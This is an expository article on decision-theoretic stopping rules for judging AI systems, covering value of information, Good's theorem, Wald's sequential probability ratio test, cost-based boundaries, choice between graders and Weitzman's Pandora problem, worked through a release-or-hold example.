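# Costly evidence and stopping rules in judging AI systems

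## The decision problem and what a piece of evidence is worth

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts that the chooser does not know. Part of it deals with choosers who can learn some of those facts before they act. A doctor may order another scan before operating, and a company may run more tests on its artificial intelligence (AI) system before releasing it. More evidence tends to improve the final choice, but each piece takes money, time or computation, and eventually the next piece is not worth getting. Statisticians, economists and philosophers worked out the core of the theory between the 1930s and the 1960s.

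Evaluators of AI systems face the same problem. An evaluator is anyone who must reach a verdict on an AI system, whether its developer, a government institute, a regulator, a buyer, an ordinary user or another AI model acting as an automated judge. Each has to decide which evidence to ask for and when to stop asking. The sensible answer depends on the evaluator's cost structure, which consists of the price of a piece of evidence, the loss from each kind of wrong verdict, and who bears that loss.

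### The parts of the problem

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), a founding text of the field, begins by listing what the decision maker must write down before any analysis. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world, or hypotheses, and gives each a prior, which is its probability before the new evidence comes in. They also list the available experiments, the possible outcomes, and the terminal acts, which are the final verdicts or actions, such as releasing a system or holding it back. Finally, they assign a number to how good or bad each combination of experiment, outcome, act and state would be. Evaluators can conveniently express these numbers as losses, with zero for a correct verdict and a positive amount for each kind of mistake. An observation is one piece of evidence obtained at a cost, and a stopping rule, fixed in advance, determines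 from the evidence so far whether to make another observation or decide.

Evidence changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. If a system is either "bad" or "safe", the odds of "bad" are the probability of "bad" divided by the probability of "safe". After an observation,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is bad than if it is safe. A ratio above 1 moves the evaluator towards "bad", a ratio below 1 towards "safe", and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Where the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, their ratios simply multiply, so the evaluator can keep a running product. (Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 works on that product.)

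The observations in an AI evaluation usually come from a set of items, each a single test question or task. The evaluator may run the model on the whole set several times, and each pass is an epoch. One run of the model on one item is a trial, so 100 items over five epochs make 500 trials. A grader then turns each output into a score, often just pass or fail. The grader may be a human expert, a large language model acting as a judge, or a short program that compares the answer with a key.

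### A running example

Suppose an AI system is either safe or bad. A safe system fails 2% of the tests an evaluator can run on it, and a bad one fails 10%. The evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. The loss is 100 for releasing a bad system, 20 for holding back a safe one, and 0.05 for each test, all in the same unit. The tests are independent trials on fresh items, and the grader makes no mistakes. Real evaluations are messier in all these respects, but these simplifications keep the arithmetic small enough to check by hand.

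Without any testing, the expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50 from release and 0.5 × 20 = 10 from holding, so holding is better. In general, if *p* is the probability that the system is bad, the expected loss is 100*p* from release and 20(1 − *p*) from holding. The two are equal at *p* = 1/6, and release is better below that. So release is the better choice when the evaluator thinks the system is more than five times as likely to be safe as bad, even if the evaluator isn't certain that it's safe.

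A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and a passed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. A failure shifts the odds much more than a pass does, so an evaluator who hopes to release the system has to collect many passes.

### Perfect and imperfect information

How much should the evaluator be willing to pay for tests? Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, approached such questions in a 1966 paper on the value of information (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He asked what one would pay a clairvoyant to reveal the unknown quantity before one acts. He pointed out that this amount, the expected value of perfect information, is an upper limit on the worth of any real experiment about the same quantity.

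In the running example, an evaluator with perfect information would release every safe system and hold every bad one, reducing the loss to zero. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 10, the entire current expected loss. (The lecture notes *The value of information* state the general rule that when a correct decision incurs no loss, the expected value of perfect information equals the expected loss of the best available act.) At 0.05 a test, any fixed plan of more than 200 tests costs more than its information could be worth.

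Real tests leave some uncertainty, and Raiffa and Schlaifer valued them using what they called preposterior analysis. For each possible test result, the evaluator finds the best terminal decision and its expected loss, then averages these losses, weighted by the probability of each result. The expected value of sample information is the amount by which this average falls below the expected loss of deciding now. The evaluator then subtracts the price of the tests.

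That subtraction assumes that sampling costs and the consequences of the verdict can be measured on one scale, and that the decision maker's utility is linear along it. Raiffa and Schlaifer, who spelled out this assumption, thought it less restrictive than it sounds. For example, a clinic director choosing between two drugs can measure both the sampling costs and the consequences in patients cured, including any cures lost among the patients in the trial. The director can convert side effects into the same unit by asking how much higher a cure rate would make up for them. When attitudes to risk matter, definitions of what evidence is worth can differ. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that some writers measure the rise in expected utility, while others, following Howard, measure the most that one should pay for the evidence. The two definitions agree in the running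 example because the losses add up linearly.

### One test is worth nothing

If the system passes a single test, the odds of "bad" fall from 1 to 0.918, a probability of about 48%. If it fails, they rise to 5, a probability of about 83%. Both probabilities are far above 1/6, so the evaluator holds the system back either way. Because the test cannot change the decision, its expected value is exactly 0, and it is not worth its price of 0.05.

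Many people would say that an evaluator should stop testing when the next observation is not worth its cost. Under that rule, the evaluator here runs no tests, holds the system and accepts an expected loss of 10.

But suppose the evaluator commits to 50 tests and releases the system if it fails at most one. The evaluator then releases a bad system with probability 0.034 and holds back a safe one with probability 0.264. The expected loss from these errors is 0.5 × 100 × 0.034 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.264, or about 4.3. Adding 2.5 for the cost of the tests brings the total expected loss to about 6.8 instead of 10, so the one-step look-ahead rule gives the wrong answer.

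| Tests in the batch | Release if there are | Expected loss from the verdict | Value of the batch | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never release) | 10.00 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 18 | (never release) | 10.00 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| 19 | no failures | 9.94 | 0.06 | 0.95 | −0.89 |
| 21 | no failures | 8.93 | 1.07 | 1.05 | +0.02 |
| 50 | at most 1 failure | 4.33 | 5.67 | 2.50 | +3.17 |
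| 70 | at most 2 failures | 2.86 | 7.14 | 3.50 | +3.64 |

After 18 straight passes, the probability of "bad" is still 17.8%, slightly above the threshold, and a nineteenth pass brings it below. A batch of 18 or fewer tests is therefore worth nothing, because no result could change the decision. The smallest batch worth its cost has 21 tests, and the best size for a single batch is about 70.

The value of several observations together is therefore not simply the sum of their separate values. Howard found the same thing on a smaller scale in a bidding problem. A company bidding for a job knows only that its own cost lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and that its rivals' lowest bid lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 and learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, but learning both would add 29/96, which is 1/96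 more than the sum of the separate gains.

### Can free evidence do harm?

No entry in the table's value column is below zero, so a batch is a bad buy only when its price exceeds its value. The British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967, showing that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability is correct relative to whatever evidence one has. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

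The proof uses a grid with a row for each act and a column for each possible result of the experiment. Each cell holds the act's utility summed over the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by the probability that it is true and the result occurs. An agent who decides without looking must choose one row, and its expected utility is the sum of that row. An agent who looks first, such as an evaluator with one test to run, can choose the best cell in each column. Since this agent could still choose the same row in every column, looking first cannot do worse. It does strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result.

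*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains this geometrically. The utility of the best act, plotted against the agent's belief, is a convex curve because it is the upper edge of several straight lines, one for each act. Evidence can move the belief to different points, but their average is the original belief. Because the curve is convex, its average height at those points is at least its height at the original belief. If all the points lie on one straight stretch, as they do with the single test, the two heights are equal and the evidence is worth nothing.

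Each premise of the argument has drawn objections, and some of them matter a good deal for evaluators.

The theorem requires the evidence to be free. No evidence is entirely free, since someone at least has to read it, so Good claimed the result only where the cost is negligible. Where the cost is larger, the theorem still guarantees that the evidence's value before costs is not negative, and the evaluator then subtracts the cost.

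Good also assumed that the agent learns the result for certain, but an evaluator often learns only that a fallible grader has marked an answer wrong. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to agents who use Richard Jeffrey's rule to revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence. In many practical cases, it is simpler to treat the grader's mark as the observation and include the grader's error rate in the likelihood ratio.

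A third premise is that the agent has one definite prior and maximises expected utility. An agent that cannot settle on one prior may instead use a set of them and judge each policy by its worst expected result across the set. For such an agent, free information can have negative value. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), though, the value cannot be negative in a single decision if the agent may also choose a policy that ignores the signal. This is a good reply, but it requires that the agent can stick to that policy after seeing the signal.

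The premise that probably causes the most trouble in practice is that the agent will update correctly and then choose the best act. People do not always do so. Suppose the evaluator in the running example is easily impressed and would release the system after a single pass. A free test then raises the expected loss from 10 to 45.2, because nine bad systems in ten pass one test. A defender of Good can fairly answer that the fault lies in the evaluator's response, not in the evidence, and that an evaluator who foresees this weakness can fix the release rule before looking. But the theorem does not apply to an evaluator who neither responds correctly nor fixes the rule in advance.

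Finally, neither looking at the evidence nor choosing an act may change the thing in question. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this independence of states from acts among the theorem's conditions, along with consistency over time and a proper prior. A prior that gives two hypotheses even odds is automatically proper. The independence condition fails in games, where other players respond to what one does, and more information can then lower expected utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the reason in its presuppositions. A regulator could face this problem if a developer learned which test the regulator would read and trained the system to pass it. The evaluator can include the developer's reaction in the description of the problem and count its harm against looking.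 The calculation then works, but the theorem no longer guarantees that looking helps, so the evaluator has to work that out case by case.

### Informative and worthless

Good's inequality allows the value of evidence to be zero. People can easily underestimate how often this happens because they tend to equate useful evidence with evidence that reduces uncertainty. Howard's paper opens by objecting to this confusion. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so losing one's whole fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision maker must also consider the consequences.

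The batch of 18 tests is informative by most everyday standards, but it is worth nothing here because the evaluator holds the system back after every possible result. If the system passes all 18, the evaluator's probability that it is bad drops from 50% to about 18%. If it fails two, the probability rises to about 86%. On average, the batch removes roughly a third of the evaluator's uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy.

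Shannon's measure of uncertainty is highest at even odds, but perfect information is worth most when the evaluator is indifferent between the two decisions, at *p* = 1/6. It is worth 16.7 there, compared with 10 at even odds. An evaluator who already thinks a system is probably safe may therefore gain more from certainty than one who has no idea.

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) works through a comparable case in insurance. If a person thinks a loss is so unlikely that she buys no cover, a small piece of news about the risk has no value to her because she still wouldn't buy any.

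### One decisive document or many small studies

Whether looking only one step ahead misleads depends on how much effect a single observation can have. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) examined two professional tasks that differ in this respect. In both, a searcher reads down a ranked list of documents, pays for each one, and must then choose between two actions.

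The patent task is to decide whether to file an application or abandon it. One earlier document that describes the same invention is enough reason to abandon it. Finding such a relevant document makes the odds that prior art exists infinite. An irrelevant document multiplies those odds by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability that a document at that place in the list would be relevant if prior art existed. Because *r* is higher near the top of the list, an irrelevant document there lowers the odds much more than one near the bottom.

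The medical task is to decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test, based on whether it detects more than 75% of true cases. No single study is enough to settle this, so each study with usable data is added to a pooled statistical estimate. Each shifts the estimate somewhat, and large studies shift it more than small ones. The running example has the same structure, because the searcher has to reach a verdict from the accumulated evidence.

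Under Fletcher and Stevenson's basic rule, Greedy, the searcher keeps reading as long as the probability that the next document matters, multiplied by the expected value of perfect information, exceeds the cost of reading it. A second version, Batch, applies the same comparison to the next several documents together. Fletcher and Stevenson compare both rules with older methods, most of which aim at recall, the share of all relevant documents that the searcher finds.

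Greedy did well on patents. It stopped after an average of 3.4 documents and made the right decision in 89% of cases, with a high bar for abandoning an application and a penalty of 0.001 per document read, on a scale where the four payoffs sum to 1. A method that keeps reading until it can certify a target level of recall was right every time, but it needed 2,148 documents and ended with a large net loss. Batch did no better than Greedy here (0.224 against 0.225 in net utility), as expected when one document can overturn the decision.

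On the medical reviews, Batch did better than Greedy at all three decision thresholds, scoring 0.223 against 0.188 at the strictest. Fletcher and Stevenson suggest that a single study may not be worth reading on its own although a group of studies can change the decision, as with the 50 tests. The evidence for this is thin. The two policies read almost the same number of documents (465 and 462), and Batch decided 94% of the 68 test cases correctly against Greedy's 90%, a difference of only three cases. At the most lenient threshold, a crude budget of 100 documents did better than both.

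The derivation also has a flaw. Fletcher and Stevenson justify Greedy by claiming that one document can never be worth more than the product in their rule, but their own patent case contradicts this. While the searcher leans towards filing, the next document is worth *r* times the value of perfect information. The rule multiplies this by the current probability that prior art exists. If that probability has fallen to 10%, the rule gives only a tenth of the document's worth, and the searcher may stop too early. The measured results are still valid because they record what each policy earned, but a searcher who used the correct value might have earned more.

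## When to stop: Wald's test and the rule based on costs

The best single batch in the running example has about 70 tests, and the evaluator pays for all of them even if the first five fail. In sequential testing, the evaluator looks at each result as it arrives and can stop once the answer is clear. The best-known rule for doing this came from a wartime complaint about naval ammunition.

### A captain's complaint

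During the Second World War, the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which advised the US military. The Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account of the standard method, which was to fire a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, and call one design better if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned officer would often see much earlier that one design was plainly better.

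Wallis and Friedman saw that a test could be slightly inefficient at any fixed sample size and still be better overall because it often ended early. They couldn't fully solve the problem, so they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes a letter in which Wallis later recalled Wald's reactions. Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he phoned to say the idea was logical but such tests would probably turn out weaker than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say they were stronger and he knew how to build them.

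The idea had a precursor in factory inspection. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig designed schemes in 1929 that drew a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first was inconclusive. Wald's version, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), allows a decision after every observation.

### The test and its two boundaries

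Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in and stops when the product rises to an upper boundary *A* or falls to a lower boundary *B*. In practice, the evaluator keeps a running sum of the ratios' logarithms, because adding is easier than multiplying. In the running example, where a safe system fails 2% of tests and a bad one fails 10%, a failure adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the sum and a pass subtracts 0.085.

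The boundaries come from the error rates that the evaluator will accept. Let α be the probability of holding back a safe system and β the probability of releasing a bad one. Consider any sequence of results that takes the product up to *A*. That sequence is at least *A* times as probable from a bad system as from a safe one. Adding up all such sequences gives the total probability of a "hold" verdict under each hypothesis, so

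1 − β ≥ *A*α, and by the same reasoning at the lower boundary, β ≤ *B*(1 − α).

Wald treated both as equalities and solved for the boundaries:

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

With both error rates at 5%, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19, so the running sum must reach +2.94 or −2.94 for the test to stop. It takes 35 straight passes to clear a system, and each failure cancels about 19 passes. Two failures condemn the system if both come within the first five tests. After that, the passes have lowered the sum enough that a third failure is needed.

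How long does this take on average? Wald found an identity that makes the calculation short. If the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, the average sum at the stopping point equals the average number of observations times the average step. This holds even though the results determine when the test stops, as long as the rule cannot look ahead. (The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove both this and the bounds on the error rates.)

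For a safe system, the average step is 0.02 × 1.609 − 0.98 × 0.0852 = −0.0513. If the sum ends exactly on a boundary, it is −2.94 with probability 95% and +2.94 with probability 5%, for an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0513 gives about 52 tests on average. For a bad system, the average step is +0.0843 and the average final sum is +2.65, which gives about 31 tests. The smallest fixed batch that keeps both error rates at or below 5% has 89 tests, and the evaluator holds the system back if it fails five or more of them.

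The sum rarely ends exactly on a boundary, though. A passed test moves it only slightly, so it ends just beyond the lower boundary, but a failed test can carry it well beyond the upper one. Statisticians call this excess overshoot. The extra evidence makes the verdicts more reliable than planned, but collecting it takes more tests. In the running example, counting all the possible paths gives true error rates of about 3.0% for safe systems and 4.9% for bad ones. The average number of tests is about 55 for a safe system and 38 for a bad one, so Wald's approximation is quite good for safe systems and rather optimistic for bad ones.

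Overshoot matters more when each observation is very informative. QuantEcon simulated a test between two distributions that overlap little, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. The actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the test stopped after 1.59 observations on average. An evaluator with evidence that strong could set the stopping thresholds closer together and still meet the targets.

### What the optimality theorem promises

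The saving over a fixed batch holds beyond this example. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test, fixed-batch or sequential, with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect to shorten the test for safe systems by lengthening it for bad ones.

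Their proof showed that every SPRT has the lowest expected total cost of any rule for some choice of losses and cost per observation. A rival that made no more errors and used fewer observations would have a lower expected total cost, which is impossible. Suitable losses and observation costs exist for any prior, including priors close to certainty in one hypothesis, and this is how the result covers safe and bad systems separately.

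The theorem assumes exactly two hypotheses, each specifying the probability of every result, and independent, identically distributed observations. It concerns only the average number of tests. In the running example, about one safe system in eight needs more than the 89 tests of the fixed batch. The theorem compares the SPRT with other rules at the error rates the SPRT actually achieves. This SPRT errs on only 3% of safe systems, so a rule that erred on the full 5% allowed might need slightly fewer tests.

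A more basic limitation is that the theorem takes the error rates as given. An evaluator who sets both at 5% treats the two mistakes alike, even though in the running example releasing a bad system costs 100 and holding back a safe one costs 20.

### Deriving the boundaries from costs

Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick started from the costs instead. In 1949 they solved problems of this kind by backward induction, working from the end of the process back to the beginning. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* credits them with anticipating dynamic programming, the general method Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

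Let *J*(*p*) be the lowest expected loss from here on, including the price of future tests, when the evaluator's probability that the system is bad is *p*. In the running example the evaluator can release, hold or buy another test, so

*J*(*p*) = min { 100*p*, 20(1 − *p*), 0.05 + E[*J*(*p*′)] }.

Here *p*′ is the probability after the next result, and E averages over a pass and a failure. This is the Bellman equation. The function *J* appears on both sides because the value of one more test depends on what the evaluator will do afterwards. The one-test-ahead calculation left this out, which led to the wrong conclusion that the evaluator should not test.

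To solve the equation, the evaluator puts a first guess for the cost of continuing into the right-hand side, computes an improved estimate, and repeats until the estimates converge. QuantEcon starts from zero and shows that the estimates rise towards a solution.

The answer is always to release below one probability, hold above another, and keep testing in between. If *p* is 0, releasing costs nothing and another test costs 0.05, so the evaluator should release. Likewise, it should hold if *p* is 1. The rest follows because the cost of continuing, plotted against *p*, is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch. It has this shape because free evidence cannot raise the expected cost, as Good showed. For example, if free evidence would move a belief of 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances, the cost at 20% must be at least the average of the costs at 10% and 30%.

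The expected loss from releasing is a straight line that starts below this arch at *p* = 0, so it can cross the arch at most once and stays above it after crossing. The probabilities at which release is best therefore form one unbroken stretch starting at 0. The same argument, starting from *p* = 1, shows that the probabilities at which holding is best form one unbroken stretch ending at 1.

The ends of the middle region don't change over time, because an evaluator with the same belief, the same price per test and no deadline faces the same problem at test 5 as at test 500, regardless of the money already spent. Fixed limits on the posterior correspond to fixed limits on the product of likelihood ratios, so the cost-based rule is itself an SPRT, with boundaries that reflect the prior and the losses.

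For the running example, solving the equation numerically gives a release limit of about 1.1% and a hold limit of about 92.5%. Starting from even odds, the evaluator needs about 54 straight passes to release the system, and two failures within roughly the first ten tests are enough to hold it.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a bad system | Chance of holding a safe one | Average tests if safe | Average tests if bad | Expected total loss |
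|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold without testing | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Batch of 89 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 89 | 89 | 7.3 |
| Batch of 70 | 2.4% | 16.5% | 70 | 70 | 6.4 |
| SPRT set for 5% errors | 4.9% | 3.0% | 55 | 38 | 5.1 |
| SPRT set from the costs | 1.0% | 4.9% | 83 | 36 | 3.9 |

The cost-based rule runs about 28 more tests on a safe system than the 5% version. The extra tests cost 1.4, which is well worth it because they cut the chance of releasing a bad system by a factor of five. Looking at each result as it arrives is enough on its own to lower the loss from 6.4 to 5.1, and setting the stopping boundaries correctly lowers it by almost as much again.

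### How price and losses move the boundaries

In QuantEcon's example, each wrong verdict adds 25 to the total loss and each observation adds 1.25. The decision maker keeps sampling while the probability of the second hypothesis lies between 0.256 and 0.794. Doubling the loss per observation narrows this region and cuts the average number of observations from 3.34 to 1.49. The expected total loss rises from 7.56 to 10.42, much less than double, partly because the decision maker takes fewer observations.

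Raising the loss from one kind of mistake moves both limits. When QuantEcon doubles the loss from wrongly accepting the second hypothesis, the upper limit rises from 0.794 to 0.899, so accepting that hypothesis takes stronger evidence. The lower limit also rises, from 0.256 to 0.302, so accepting the first hypothesis takes weaker evidence. The average number of observations goes up under both hypotheses because there is more to lose by being wrong. An evaluator who becomes more worried about releasing a bad system should therefore expect to test more and to hold back more safe systems.

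If observations cost too much, the middle region disappears and the evaluator should decide at once, whatever the prior. QuantEcon shows that this happens exactly when the cost of an observation reaches the largest reduction in expected loss that one observation can bring at any belief. In the running example, that maximum is 1.33, at *p* = 1/6, where the evaluator is indifferent between release and holding. An evaluator can therefore use a one-step calculation to check whether testing could ever be worthwhile, provided the evaluator does it at the belief where an observation helps most and not just at the current one.

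### Deadlines, unknown differences and repeated items

The fixed limits apply only when there is no deadline, but evaluators often have a release date. The range of *p* in which another test is worth running narrows as that date approaches. In the running example, when only one test is left, the range is 4.3% to 17.8%. Outside it, the last result either cannot change the verdict or is too unlikely to change it to justify the cost of the test. A deadline can also make testing not worth starting. An evaluator who starts from even odds and has time for 20 tests or fewer should run none and hold the system back.

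Real systems may fail at rates other than 2% and 10%. If the true rate is about 5%, passes and failures almost cancel out, so the sum drifts in neither direction. The 5% version of the SPRT then takes about 64 tests on average by Wald's approximation, more than for a safe or a bad system, and is about equally likely to reach either verdict. This may be acceptable if the evaluator chose 2% and 10% as the edges of a zone in which either verdict would do. Statisticians have also looked for tests that minimize the largest expected sample size, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* calls the Kiefer–Weiss problem.

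The rule changes more when the evaluator doesn't know how large the difference is. Suppose an evaluator compares two models item by item to decide which to adopt, scoring +1 when the first does better and −1 when the second does. If the true average score must be either +0.2 or −0.2, a tie after 400 comparisons leaves the evaluator exactly as unsure as at the start, and perfect information is still worth 0.1 per item. But if the average could be anything, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same tie is strong evidence that the models are nearly equal. The value of perfect information then falls from about 0.08 to 0.02 per item, because picking the wrong model would do little harm.

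The economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki analysed this situation in 2018. Their decision maker faces a constant cost per unit of time and starts with a normal prior over the values of two options. The best stopping boundaries narrow over time, because a long wait without a clear answer suggests that the options are close in value. They used the same model to explain why people's slower choices are often less accurate. Unlike in Wald's test of two hypotheses, a long run of inconclusive comparisons can therefore be a good reason for an evaluator to stop.

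Dependence between observations is a more serious problem. Suppose the evaluator runs each item five times in a row and the model gives the same result every time. Under the SPRT, the evaluator releases the system after 35 passes, which come from only seven different items. A single failing item counts as several failures and is enough to reject the system. A bad system passes seven items in a row with probability 48%, and a safe one fails at least one of the seven with probability 13%, so the error rates are well above the intended 5%. Here the evaluator can fix the test by treating all five runs of an item as one observation. When the dependence is only partial, the evaluator needs a model of how results on the same item are correlated. Dynamic programming still applies, but a single probability may no longer be enough to summarise what the evaluator has learned.

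### Deciding, estimating and choosing the best

The stopping rules so far are for choosing between two hypotheses. An evaluator who wants to publish a system's failure rate needs a different rule, and the natural one is to continue testing until the margin of error is small enough, whatever the estimate is. By the usual approximation, a 95% margin of one percentage point takes 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/0.01² tests, where *p* now stands for the failure rate. A system that fails 2% of the time needs about 750 tests, and one that fails 10% of the time needs about 3,460. An evaluator using the SPRT could tell the same two systems apart after a few dozen tests.

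The evaluator shouldn't take the SPRT's observed failure rate as an estimate either. If the test stops after two failures in the first five tests, the observed rate is at least 40%, even though a bad system fails only 10% of the time. Stopping on a run of failures makes the rate look too high. (Whether stopping early also weakens the evidence itself is a matter of long dispute.)

Choosing the best of several options is a different stopping problem. American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* traces the study of optimal stopping to 1875, when the mathematician Arthur Cayley found a strategy for buying lottery tickets. The most famous example is the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and can rank those seen so far. After each interview, the employer must accept or permanently reject the applicant, and succeeds only by hiring the best one of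 all.

The best policy is to reject an initial group and then take the next applicant who beats everyone so far. Suppose the employer skips a share *x* of a large pool, and the best applicant comes at a later point *t*, also measured as a share of the pool. The employer hires that person only if the best of all the earlier applicants was in the skipped group, which has probability *x*/*t*. Averaging over every *t* gives a success rate of −*x* ln *x*, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* is also 1/e. With ten applicants, the employer should skip three and will hire the best one 39.9% of the time.

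Interviews in this problem are free, and the employer stops early only because rejected applicants don't come back. A buyer choosing an AI model can usually return to one tried earlier, so the 37% rule is a poor guide. But the buyer has to pay for each trial. Suppose that quality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a trial reveals a model's score exactly, and that each trial costs 0.005 on the same scale. When the best score so far is 0.9, another trial has a one in ten chance of beating it, by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain is 0.005, the same as the cost. The buyer should therefore stop at the first model that scores 0.9 or more, however many models remain untried.

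## Which source of evidence to ask next

In Wald's test, every observation comes from one source at the same cost, and the evaluator only chooses when to stop. Real evaluators usually have several sources, so they also need a rule for choosing which to use next. For example, they can pay a human expert to grade an answer, or pay less for an automated judge that makes more mistakes.

### Information per unit of cost

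A source's information rate is the average distance by which one observation moves the running sum in Wald's test towards the truth. If hypothesis A is true and B is the alternative, the rate is

*I*(A) = Σ P(*x* | A) × ln [P(*x* | A) / P(*x* | B)],

where the sum runs over the possible results *x*. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It usually has a different value when B is true. In the running example, the two rates are simply the sizes of the average steps in Wald's test, 0.051 for a safe system and 0.084 for a bad one.

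Chernoff used this quantity to choose between experiments in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992). At each step, his procedure takes the hypothesis that best fits the results so far, treats it as true, and picks the experiment that separates it fastest from its rivals. With two hypotheses, this is the experiment with the highest information rate under the one that currently fits better. Chernoff proved that the procedure is asymptotically optimal for finitely many hypotheses, meaning that its total cost approaches the lowest possible as the cost per observation approaches zero and tests grow long. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the results to infinitely many hypotheses.

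When prices differ, the evaluator should compare sources by their information rate per unit of cost. Suppose the running sum has to move a long way before the test can stop. Its expected movement is the sum, over all sources, of the expected number of observations times the source's information rate. A source with price *c* and rate *I* therefore supplies evidence at *c*/*I* per unit, and the evaluator pays least by buying only from the source with the lowest *c*/*I*. This calculation ignores overshoot and any observations bought from the wrong source while the evidence favored the wrong hypothesis. Those extra costs stay roughly constant as the test gets longer, so they become a smaller share of the total.

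The evaluator in the running example now has two graders, an expert and an automated judge. The expert makes no mistakes, and a test graded by the expert costs 0.05, as before. A test graded by the judge costs 0.025. The judge catches every real failure but also marks 5% of good answers as failures, so with this judge a safe system fails 6.9% of its tests and a bad one fails 14.5%.

| Grader | Price per test | Information per test if safe | Information per test if bad | Cost of moving the odds 1,000-fold if safe | Cost of moving the odds 1,000-fold if bad |
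|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.084 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Automated judge | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The judge gives more evidence for the money if the system is safe, and the expert gives more if it is bad. A pass is equally strong evidence from either grader, because neither ever passes a real failure. Clearing a safe system mostly takes passes, which the judge supplies at half the price. But a fail from the judge multiplies the odds of "bad" by only 2.1, compared with 5 for a fail from the expert. In a long test, the evaluator should therefore use the judge while the evidence favours "safe" and switch to the expert while it favours "bad". The judge would be better in both cases if it cost less than about 41% of the expert's price, and the expert would be better in both if the judge cost more than about 55%.

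All this requires the evaluator to know how often the judge is wrong. If the judge fails 10% of good answers and the evaluator assumes 5%, the running sum drifts towards "bad" even when the system is safe, and more tests make the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict.

### Opening Pandora's boxes

Both graders provide evidence about the same fact. A buyer who tries several AI models to adopt the best one has a different problem, because she learns a separate fact from each trial. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, using the story of Pandora. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value *V*. She knows the probabilities of the possible values in each box, pays a fee *c* to open one, and keeps only one prize.

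Weitzman gave each box a reservation value *z*, which solves

*c* = E[max(*V* − *z*, 0)].

A box's reservation value is the amount *z* such that, if Pandora already holds a prize worth *z*, the expected improvement from opening the box equals the fee. The buyer's cutoff of 0.9 at the end of the previous section was a reservation value. Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, continue in descending order, and stop when the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the highest remaining reservation value.

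Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models, and each trial costs 2. An established model will score 60 or 80 with equal probability. A new one will score 100 with probability 20% and 40 otherwise. For the established model, 0.5 × (80 − *z*) = 2 gives a reservation value of 76. For the new one, 0.2 × (100 − *z*) = 2 gives 90. The new model has the higher reservation value, so the buyer should try it first, even though its average score is 52 and the established model's is 70. If the new model scores 100, the buyer adopts it and saves the cost of the second trial. Trying the new model first yields 72.4 on average after costs, compared with 72.0 for the reverse order.

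No other policy can beat 72.4. Suppose an outsider offers to pay for each trial in return for any part of the adopted model's score above its reservation value. By the definition of *z*, the outsider at best breaks even, so the deal cannot hurt the buyer. With the deal, trials are free and each score is capped at its reservation value, so the buyer can do no better than the average of the larger capped score, which is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 68 = 72.4. Weitzman's rule achieves this without the deal because the buyer always adopts any model that scores above its reservation value.

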